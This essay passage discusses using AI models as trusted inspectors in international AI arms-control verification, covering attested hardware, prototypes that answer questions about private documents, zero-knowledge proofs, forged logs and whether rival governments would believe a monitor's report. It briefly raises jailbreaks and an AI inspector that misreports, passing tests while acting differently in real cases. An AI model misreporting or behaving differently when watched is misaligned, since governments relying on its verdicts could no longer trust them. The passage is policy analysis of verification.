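An AI system could also examine records that a host would never show to foreigners. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose using a capable model as a trusted third party that has strict limits on its inputs and outputs and keeps no memory of the task. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that similar AI inspectors might take one to four years to develop. They warned that a model capable enough for some tasks might not be trustworthy, and that the models would need to better resist jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its rules.

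At the depot, both sides would first agree on the model, the permitted answers and the question, such as whether any training run had exceeded 10^24 operations. The host would load the model into a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip would then sign a hash of the software along with a random number that the foreign government had just chosen, which would prove that the signature was new. The host would then supply its logs, and the model would read them and answer. A filter would let out only a permitted answer, and the computer would erase everything else.

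Parts of this system exist. Cankaya describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI reads private files and can answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". In a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, Claude used readings such as power use and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a prototype that answers questions about private documents. They trained its model not to repeat secrets and added a second component that rewords any answer that would reveal one. The model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

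Their prototype requires everyone to trust the company that made the chip, such as Intel or Nvidia, and they did not try to prevent leaks through side channels such as timing. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept an American chip's signature as proof, as would American officials with a Huawei chip. Cankaya's three computers would avoid that problem, but nobody has built the whole system.

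Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust any chip, but they are slow. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds to prove that a fairly small language model had processed about 2,000 tokens, or fragments of text, once. That might be fast enough for checking occasional samples. The proofs are also much better suited to matters of calculation, such as the number of operations in a training run, than to matters of judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that, even without secrecy, there are known limits on how efficiently anyone can verify claims that need an outside judgement, such as a doctor's opinion of whether someone is fit for work. A claim that developers were aiming at AGI is closer to this kind.

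The inspector would also depend on the host to supply genuine logs. At a declared data centre, it could compare them with hashes that the foreign government had received during the work. A secret site would have no such hashes, and its operators could give the inspector logs from unrelated work, such as a weather simulation. An AI inspector would therefore mainly help a state that had registered a sensitive site and wanted to prove its innocence.

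### Who would be persuaded

The monitor's owner can be fairly sure that no outsider has altered it, because its engineers can compare hashes, read the access logs and run tests whenever they like. These checks should not convince a hostile government, because the owner controls the hashes, the logs and the tests and could falsify the results.

A rival would have better reason to believe results it had helped produce. It could analyse the raw data itself, choose the planted cases or supply one of the computers whose outputs had to match. It could also rely on hashes it had stored before the accusation, since nobody could have changed them afterwards. Each of these requires cooperation before the crisis, and some would show the rival what the monitor looks for.

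The accused government might still reject the report, but that would be harder to justify to others if it had chosen the tests itself and accepted the monitor's earlier reports. That history would also help countries without their own monitors judge the report.

These remedies would help most in exposing forged inputs, a biased owner or a hacker. They would help less against an AI that misreports, even one the governments owned jointly, because both governments could inspect the same model, watch it pass the same tests and still not know how it would behave in a real case.

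Time is another constraint. Allies have spent decades developing trusted devices that give a yes-or-no answer about a single object, and *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* still describes assuring both sides at once as a challenge. If a monitor accused the depot within the next year or two, the monitor's owner would probably have no jointly built system to point to. The owner could instead give the other governments' analysts the freight records and the chips' serial numbers as a starting point.
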